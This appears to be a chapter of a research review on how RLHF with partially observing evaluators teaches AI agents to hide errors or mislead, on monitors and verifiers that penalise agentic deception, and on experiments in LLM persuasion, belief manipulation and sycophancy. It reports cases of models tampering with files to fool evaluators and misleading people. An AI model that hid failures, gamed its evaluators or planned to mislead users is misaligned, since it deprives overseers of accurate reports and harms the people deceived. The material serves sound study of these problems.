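Developers train many language models on similar judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the behaviour people want from a language model is hard to write as a formula, so people compare the model's outputs and choose the better ones. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, while keeping it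 close to the version it started from.

The people who make these comparisons often miss something important. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 case in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching videos of it sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT users who rate an answer without seeing the web pages it draws on.

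### What RLHF learns from a partial view

Lang and colleagues describe the problem mathematically. Let ξ be everything that happened while the AI worked, and let o be the sequence of observations that reached the evaluator. She forms a belief B(ξ|o) about what happened. Her beliefs make up a matrix **B**, with a row for each thing she might see and a column for each thing that might have happened. If G(ξ) is the return, the total value of ξ to her, then the return she thinks the AI earned is

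(**B**·G)(o) = Σ_ξ B(ξ|o) G(ξ)

She compares outputs by the Boltzmann rule, using these apparent returns. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so it treats her choices as evidence about what really happened. With enough comparisons, it selects the policy with the highest average apparent return, whatever its true return.

This can go wrong in two ways, both defined by comparison with a policy that is truly best for her. In **deceptive inflation**, the AI's policy makes her overestimate its work more, on average, than the best policy does, and also looks better to her. In **overjustification**, the AI's policy makes her underestimate its work less than the best policy does, but has a lower true return. The AI has then given up too much return to show her what it did.

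If observations involve no randomness and RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one, at least one of these must occur. The gap between a policy's apparent and true returns equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. The policy that RLHF prefers looks better than the best policy but is worse, so its gap is larger. It must therefore have a larger average overestimate or a smaller average underestimate than the best policy.

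In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, compares the two failures to a child who has to clean the house and either sweeps dirt under the couch or keeps carrying a broom through the living room so that the parents notice. Emmons adds that the definition of deceptive inflation does not require the AI to model anyone's beliefs, since it can learn the behavior by trial and error as long as hiding the dirt earns more approval.

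### An installation that fails silently

In the paper's main example, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software toolkit that needs them. The agent gets 1 point for the drivers and another 10 if CUDA works, but loses 5 if the CUDA installation fails. It can also suppress error messages. In the version below, it loses 6 points for a failure it hides, because the evaluator would rather know about it.

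The evaluator sees only a log. If it reports the drivers and nothing else, the agent may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or it may have hidden a failure, for a total of −5. If she gives a hidden failure the probability h, this log looks to her as if it is worth

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−5) = 1 − 6h

The table shows the average returns in two situations.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True return (CUDA works 50% of the time, h = 0.5) | Apparent return | True return (CUDA works 10% of the time, h = 0.9) | Apparent return |
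|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first situation, the agent should try CUDA and log any error, but RLHF teaches it to hide errors. This is deceptive inflation, because the evaluator overestimates the agent's work by 1.5 points on average. A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this, because hiding errors no longer looks better than logging them once h exceeds 5/6.

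In the second situation, the evaluator's suspicion causes the failure. CUDA will probably not install, so the agent should stop, but stopping leaves a log that makes a suspicious evaluator think the agent hid errors. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to try the installation anyway and leave any errors visible, which is called overjustification. No level of suspicion would teach the agent to stop, because trying the installation with errors hidden always looks better. It leaves the same log as stopping if CUDA fails to install, and a visible success if CUDA installs.

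An evaluator can also be too trusting. In another example, a successful installation produces no message unless the agent prints a long log, which the evaluator doesn't want. If the installation works half the time and printing the log loses the agent 1 point, the agent learns to skip the installation when the evaluator thinks there is more than a 30% chance that a missing message means success, and to print the log when she thinks the chance is lower.

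Lang and colleagues also trained simulated agents on both examples. The agents changed their behaviour at the predicted levels of suspicion in the first example and, with four exceptions, at the predicted levels of trust in the second. These results confirm the calculations but are little evidence of how often real evaluators hold such beliefs. The errors would disappear on average if an evaluator knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, because she could work out how well it does without seeing any log. Lang and colleagues consider such an evaluator unrealistic.

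### When the evaluator's beliefs are known

If a developer knew **B**, training could use it to look for returns that explain the evaluator's choices given what she believed. Lang and colleagues tried this in four cases where standard RLHF had failed. This method found the best policy in three of them, although they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the remaining case, which is the first situation in the table, the agent still hid errors.

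A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices show only the average value she places on success with and without suppression, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent suppressed the messages. Her choices fit a value of 11 for both kinds of success just as well as they fit 51 with suppression and 1 without it, because 0.2 × 51 + 0.8 × 1 = 11. An AI that learned the second pair of values would have a strong incentive to suppress messages, and further comparisons of the same kind would never correct it.

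In general, her choices cannot distinguish G from G + G′ + c, where c is any constant and G′ is any change in the returns that satisfies

**B**·G′ = 0

G′ must also be a sum of rewards for individual states, which rules out some changes. The changes that remain are called the ambiguity. The constant is harmless, but G′ can make a terrible policy look ideal. In the umbrella example, an observer could not separate a woman's beliefs from her values, whereas here the observer can't recover the values even though it knows the beliefs exactly.

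Whether there is ambiguity depends on the task. There is none in the example with the long log, because other logs determine the value of stopping, and the value of a silent success then follows from the average. Without ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But Lang and colleagues construct an ambiguous case in which the correction can lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF does, depending on which of the returns that fit the evaluator's choices it uses.

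### Modelling what evaluators notice

Nobody could write out **B** for a real task, and people don't assign a probability to every possible history. Lang and Forré instead assume that evaluators think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid, is simple or contains a security vulnerability.

Their human belief model describes how strongly each feature ω is present in what happened, λ_ω(ξ), and how strongly the evaluator believes it is present after seeing o, ε_ω(o). If R_ω is the unknown value she places on each feature, then

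true return = Σ_ω λ_ω(ξ) R_ω

her rating = Σ_ω ε_ω(o) R_ω

Suppose a person rates a valid piece of code at 5 because she missed its vulnerability. If she never notices a vulnerability in anything she rates, her ratings don't show how she feels about vulnerabilities, and an AI could conclude that she likes them. But if she also rates another valid piece at −15 because she spots its vulnerability, a system that knows what she noticed each time can infer that validity is worth 5 to her and a vulnerability is worth −20. It can then correct the first piece's score from 5 to −15.

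A belief model is complete if the ratings determine the true returns. For any change R′ in the feature values that prior knowledge allows, this requires:

if Σ_ω ε_ω(o) R′_ω = 0 for every o, then Σ_ω λ_ω(ξ) R′_ω = 0 for every ξ

A change that affects none of her ratings must also affect none of the true returns. This holds if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations she sometimes believes she sees. So she can make many mistakes, as long as she sometimes notices each kind of problem.

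The developer does not need the evaluator's exact belief model. Another model *covers* it if, for every set of feature values she might have, the other model has values that give the same true returns and the same ratings. Lang and Forré prove that a covering model recovers the true returns if it is also complete. These two requirements can conflict, because a model flexible enough to cover many possible evaluators may leave more ambiguity than the true one.

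To avoid specifying features by hand, they propose using the activations of a large language model:

1. The model reads what the evaluator saw, and its activations stand in for the features she believed were present.
2. A linear probe learns to predict her ratings from these activations.
3. The model then reads the full record of what the AI did, and the same probe scores those activations.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the AI on these scores.

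The approach relies on evidence that language models represent many human concepts linearly. The first step is the hardest, because the model may detect things that the evaluator overlooked. Lang and Forré suggest prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable version of it. But the prompt might change what the model writes without changing its activations. The story tests described earlier are also discouraging, because models often failed to ignore what a character had missed until researchers deleted it from the text.

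The method is simplest when the evaluator's only disadvantage is missing information, because developers can hide the same information from the model. The main difference from ordinary RLHF is then that the reward model sees only what the evaluator saw while it learns from her ratings. Lang and Forré left experiments to future work and recommended starting with simulated evaluators whose beliefs are known.

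### Asking the AI what it knows

A developer could also ask the AI what really happened, but the AI may learn to answer with what a person would conclude instead of what it knows. Paul Christiano and colleagues posed this problem in 2021 under the name "eliciting latent knowledge".

Suppose developers train the installation agent to answer the question "Did you try to install CUDA?", using cases where they think they know the answer. The agent could answer from its own information, or it could predict what an evaluator would conclude from the log. Both strategies give the same answers whenever the evaluators are right, so training on those cases favors neither. After a hidden failure, an agent using the second strategy answers "no" if the evaluators would believe it had stopped. If the training data include cases where the evaluators were fooled, the second strategy scores higher. An accurate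 model of people's beliefs therefore makes it easier for an AI to learn the wrong strategy.

The proposal by Lang and Forré needs information about both what the evaluator believed and what the AI knows, and has to keep the two apart. They point to studies in which researchers could sometimes tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true even when the model's output was false. Other researchers interpret those findings differently. A probe trained on statements that people know to be true or false could also be detecting what people believe, so it may not separate the AI's knowledge from human belief. Translating activations into text, as in the Anthropic work described earlier, does not yet solve this problem either, because the descriptions often contain invented details.

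Another approach is to train on questions that people can judge reliably and hope that the AI stays truthful on harder ones. Language models have generalised from easy to hard science questions, but researchers could check this only because they knew the answers to the hard ones too. AI can also help evaluators judge better. According to Lang and Forré, critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries that they would have missed. But a critic can also mislead people, so some researchers train AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge.

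In 2024, Lang and colleagues described eliciting latent knowledge as an unsolved problem. The studies above show that some information can be recovered in some settings, but they don't show how a developer could verify an answer that no person can check.

### Experiments with limited evaluators

Language models have learned to exploit evaluators who see or understand too little. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues in which a model altered a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator then believed that the model had completed a checklist. In another 2024 study, by Wen and colleagues, models misled human evaluators who had limited time or expertise into overrating answers to questions and programming tasks.

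Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, tested a remedy that does not model the evaluator's beliefs. They argue that belief states written out by hand do not transfer to open-ended tasks. In their method, one language model works as an agent and earns a reward based on a partial view of its work. A second model, the monitor, reads the full record and describes any deception it finds. A third, the verifier, checks the monitor's claim against the record and gives it a score V:

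- +c if the monitor correctly exposes deception
- 0 if it correctly reports that there was none
- −c if it is wrong

The monitor is rewarded with V, and the agent receives

reward from the partial view − λV

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The monitor keeps learning during training, and faster than the agent, so that the agent cannot simply find a trick that a fixed monitor would miss.

Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, the agent does best by not deceiving anyone. The result also holds for an imperfect verifier if its average score for any claim is off by less than c/2 and the penalty outweighs the gains from deception. Neighbouring scores are c apart, so errors this small cannot make a false claim score higher than a correct one.

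They tested the method on three small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in role-playing, web search and simulated shopping. It reduced deception in role-playing by 26.0% more than the best alternative. Success without deception was 15.3% higher in search and 39.8% higher in shopping than with the best alternative. The gains persisted when a notably weaker model monitored a stronger agent.

These results suggest that developers should check the full record when they have one, before trying to correct for what evaluators believe. But the method can penalise only what the record reveals and the verifier can confirm. If the log is missing the error message, or nobody can tell whether the code is safe, the monitor has the same problem as the evaluator. The proof doesn't establish that a language model is accurate enough to serve as the verifier, particularly against agents much more capable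 than the ones in these tests.

### Why a helpful assistant might hide something

An AI that RLHF has trained to hide errors pursues approval at the person's expense. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether an assistant that fully shares a person's goals would ever reduce what she can see. An action counts as observation interference if another available action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but give her a more informative observation in Blackwell's sense.

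Often the assistant should instead reveal its failures. Suppose CUDA installs half the time on a machine that keeps no log. The person can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only when CUDA works, and the average value rises from 0 to 0.5. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere if the person plays optimally.

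This changes when the assistant knows something that it can't tell her. In another example, a person chooses from a list of CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software. Its best action is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. If she knows nothing about how the assistant chose what to remove, the shorter list gives her less information. If she knows its rule, she can tell from the list which versions will work. Emmons and colleagues therefore distinguish interference by a single action from interference by a whole policy, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids the second kind.

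The assistant may also interfere with what she sees to learn what she wants. Suppose she is choosing between two ordinary computers, and the assistant will later have to choose between an ordinary computer and one with graphics chips. It can make one of her options look as if it has graphics chips and see which she picks. Without this interference, her choice could reveal her preference only through an agreed code, such as choosing the first computer to mean "I prefer graphics chips". If she can tell the assistant her preference directly, it has no need to interfere.

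Finally, she may choose better with less information. Suppose one of two settings is worth nothing and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 point or 7. A summary identifies the better setting, and the full manual also gives its value. If she reads only the summary, she compares an expected value of 4 with 0. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she then earns 3.93 points on average, compared with 3.86 after reading the manual, because she makes more mistakes when she knows that the better setting is worth only 1 point.

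This advantage is small and depends heavily on the Boltzmann rule. Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by noting that a long manual is easier to misread, but the rule does not include length or difficulty. Jacob and colleagues raised the same objection about planning. People may also have good reasons to be careless when the stakes are small.

| Situation | Does the best help ever require interference? |
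|---|---|
| She plays optimally, and the assistant has no private information | No |
| She plays optimally, but the assistant has information it can't communicate | Yes, by single actions but not by its whole policy |
| She follows her immediate preferences and can't communicate them | Yes, in both senses |
| Both can communicate freely | No |
| She is Boltzmann-rational | Yes, in both senses, even if neither has private information |

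The results about communication assume that messages take no effort and that each side understands the other. Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter in practice because neither assumption always holds.

In another simulation, a person chose among five products. Each had one quality that only she could see and another that the assistant could see for some of the products, and the assistant could hide products from her. Hiding any product made the outcome worse when the assistant had no private information, but hiding helped more as the assistant knew more. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products and so making the choice for her, even though it knew less about the products than she did.

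An assistant that followed this result would need to judge accurately how badly she chooses. If it underestimated her, it would take away good options, and she might never find out they existed. Emmons and colleagues suggest that an assistant could tell users when it is hiding something and let them override that.

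## Using a model of someone's beliefs to mislead them

Suppose the flatmate wants to take the woman's car before she is ready, and moves her keys while she is in the shower so that she will waste time looking in the drawer. The flatmate has to know where she thinks the keys are, plan how to hide the move from her, and be willing to act against her interests. An AI system could have any of these without the others. A model that passes every false-belief test might be unable to plan a deception, and one that can plan a deception might use its planning skill only to help people.

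The *Assisted Perception* method chooses what to show a person so that her beliefs become more accurate. If a designer gave it a false belief as its target, the same mathematics could find what would best mislead her.

### Planning what to tell someone

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, tested this kind of planning with a game called MindGames. A persuader and a target consider three proposals, each of which affects three things, such as the safety of language models and the speed of their development. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target doesn't know four of them and at first prefers C. It will switch to A if it learns two particular facts, but will choose B if it learns everything. The rules forbid lying, so the persuader has to win by choosing which true statements to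 make.

The target was a program that always chose the best proposal according to its own values and what it knew. It answered questions about both but volunteered nothing. A persuader who reveals n facts at random, possibly with repeats, wins with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding the two facts that would spoil the plan, and the bracket is the chance of then including both useful facts. The result peaks at 7.5%, when n = 6.

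When the game showed persuaders what the target knew and valued, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview won 78% of the time and people won 22%. When persuaders had to find this out by asking, people won 29% of the time, while o1-preview's win rate did not significantly exceed a 10% benchmark for chance. Moore, Cooper and colleagues then tested the newer model o3 in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), first with the program as the target and later with human targets.

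| Target | Persuader | Won when the target's mind was shown | Won when it was hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 22% | 29% |
| Program | o3 | 65% | 6% |
| People with assigned values | People | 35% | 34% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 66% | 51% |
| People with their own values | People | 54% | 37% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 94% | 43% |

Against the program, o3 could often work out which facts to reveal once it knew the target's mind. When it had to find this out for itself, it asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 per game, compared with 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3, compared with 2.5), although two were enough. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 relies on associations rather than understanding how beliefs cause choices. They acknowledge that difficulty with long plans, or with such an uncooperative partner, could also explain the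 scores.

With human targets who had assigned values, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game when it could not see their beliefs and values, but it still won half the time. The information it gave them would have persuaded the program in only 2% of those games. When two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its first choice, but a person could choose the one o3 was arguing for. Some of these choices also left the target better off, so not every win was a deception.

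The results with people are less certain than those with the program. The researchers excluded more than half of the games, mostly because targets had not started with the proposal that best fitted their values. The score of 94% comes from only 18 games. o3's lead over human persuaders was significant only when the target's mental state was revealed.

### Planning what someone sees

The flatmate misleads the woman without saying anything. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* tests whether models can do the same by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. For example, a model can make Liam wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen by putting it there while he watches, sending him out and then moving it. Some goals involve beliefs about beliefs, and some combine up to three such tasks.

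Six models attempted 600 tasks, 440 of which involved a false belief. For each task, the models also answered questions about a story in which the characters already held the required beliefs. The table shows the four newer models' results on the 440 false-belief tasks.

| Model | Answered all the questions correctly | Produced the required beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
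| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

Gemini was the best of the four models at working out what characters believed, but the worst at planning how to make them hold a particular belief. Tests made up only of questions can therefore be a poor guide to whether a model could deceive someone. Forty people did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and worse than GPT-5. Both people and models were better at producing true beliefs than false ones, but the difference was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other newer models.

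The characters went wherever the model sent them and noticed everything in the room, so they were much easier to mislead than the woman. The experiment also gave the models their goals, so it does not show when a model would choose to deceive anyone.

### Arguing for false beliefs

Persuasion experiments on people's real beliefs show what models can do when instructed to mislead. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each talked with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model had instructions to argue either for or against the theory. Participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

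| Model | Change when arguing for | Change when arguing against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The instruction to be accurate cut the false persuasion by roughly two-thirds and hardly affected the arguments against conspiracies. In 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was told to promote a theory accurately, it did not do so, and often argued against the theory. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was told to promote even without the instruction to be accurate, and belief fell by 14 points.

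When GPT-4o did argue for a theory under the accuracy instruction, its arguments had 64% of their usual effect. It emphasised suggestive facts and left out context, much as a successful persuader does in MindGames. Checking each statement separately would miss this kind of deception. Correcting the model's false claims afterwards left participants believing the theory less than they had at the start.

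### Knowing the person or supplying facts

These conversations might have worked because the models understood what each participant believed, or because they produced a lot of evidence that looked convincing. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared these explanations with 76,977 people in Britain and 19 models. Giving a model personal information, such as someone's initial opinion and their reasons for it, or training it to use such information, increased its effect on opinions by only 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence increased the effect by 2.29 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

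In later experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with elite debaters, including world champions. Even after coaching, the debaters changed opinions by 4.1 points less than the models did. The models' lead disappeared when the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages, which reduced their checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Most of the models' effect faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

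A persuader who doesn't know which argument will move a listener may partly make up for this by presenting many facts, because a list of 37 claims has a good chance of including that argument. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this possibility, but their data are also consistent with simpler explanations, such as people taking a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

Smaller studies of tailoring give mixed results. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person, and gave some of the opponents details such as the participant's age and politics. GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than human opponents. The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was also more persuasive with the details than without them, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in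 *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The corrected difference is not significant (p = 0.07).

According to *Tailored to you* (2026), a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles worked better than untailored ones. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), tailored donation appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of two experiments. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worst in both, so using a poor model of someone can work less well than using none.

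All these comparisons measure the benefit of information the persuader has in advance. An "untailored" chatbot can still read what someone writes and respond to their doubts. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message. Some of that gain may come from inferring what people believe as they talk, and some from the extra facts a longer exchange allows.

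### Agreeing with what the user believes

A model can also mislead people by telling them that their existing beliefs are right. This tendency, called sycophancy, requires a model to detect the user's view but not to plan how to change it. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only if the model would have answered differently without the user's stated belief.

Models still give wrong answers that match a user's false belief. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested three models on questions accompanied by such a belief. With reasoning switched on, Qwen changed 56.1% of its initially uncertain answers to wrong ones that matched the user's belief, and Doubao changed 39.8% of its own.

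A model can shift its answers towards a user's views even if the user never states them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) gave two models records of users' earlier conversations. The records alone did not bring the models' political answers closer to the users' views. But when a model could infer those views very accurately, its answers moved towards them by a quarter to half a point on a rating scale.

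Experiments on models' activations provide stronger evidence that inferences about users cause agreement. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) asked models what they assumed about users, and "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in their answers. Probes found directions in the activations associated with these assumptions, and steering along them changed how sycophantic the models were. But the link may not hold for every model. *Social Priors* (2026) found that in one altered model, assumptions about whether users wanted emotional support no longer predicted validation, but the belief that the user was right did predict it.

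Some apparent sycophancy does not depend on the user's view. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) finds that when a user only asks "Are you sure?", without stating an opinion, a different set of attention heads suppresses the original answer.

Changing an answer because of what a user believes can also be reasonable. Suppose an assistant thinks the woman's keys are equally likely to be in the drawer or on the hook, and she is right about such things 80% of the time. If she thinks they are in the drawer, the assistant should raise its probability for the drawer from 0.5 to 0.8. It is sycophantic only if it goes further to please her. *BASIL* (2025) tries to separate sycophancy from reasonable updating by comparing how a model responds to a user's belief and to the same belief held by a third party. This works only if the user and the third party are equally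 likely to be right, and the woman may well know more about her keys than a stranger does.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that sycophancy is closely related to how models ordinarily use information in a prompt. When a source presented as reliable contradicted the user, models more often agreed with the source. Training a model to ignore users' beliefs might therefore also make it ignore useful evidence. But leaving sycophancy alone also does harm. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), earlier experiments found that agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

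### Whether to limit what AI infers about people

One reason to limit these abilities is that a system that can infer what someone believes can look for the easiest way to deceive them. GPT-5's success at producing false beliefs shows that this is possible in a simple setting. Another reason is privacy. Salvi and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems inferred personal attributes from Facebook likes, posts and photographs, so people may reveal much more than they intend to. This concern applies whether or not the information makes persuasion more effective.

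The main argument against a limit is that honesty also requires predicting what a listener will conclude. If an assistant truthfully tells the woman "Your keys were in the drawer last night", she will probably conclude that they are still there. To avoid misleading her, the assistant has to anticipate this and mention the hook. GPT-4o's accurate but misleading arguments for conspiracy theories show that a rule against false statements is not enough.

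The evidence on both sides is indirect, because none of these experiments compares models that differ only in how well they infer beliefs. Models mislead people effectively, but most of the measured gains come from supplying more claims. On the other side, telling GPT-4o to be accurate prevented much of the false persuasion without improving its model of the listener. No experiment here shows that a better model of the listener would have prevented the rest.

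It would also be hard to limit harmful uses without limiting helpful ones. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* gives the example of an assistant that draws attention to flight data so that its user realises a friend's plane will be late. An agent could use the same skill to frame another agent for something it did itself, by making some evidence easy to find and hiding the rest.

Developers can instead restrict what a system does with its inferences, as GPT-5.2's refusals to promote conspiracies suggest. They can also restrict how it communicates. Limiting models to human speed and message length reduced their effect on opinions by about 4 points, roughly ten times the increase from personal information in the 2025 experiments.
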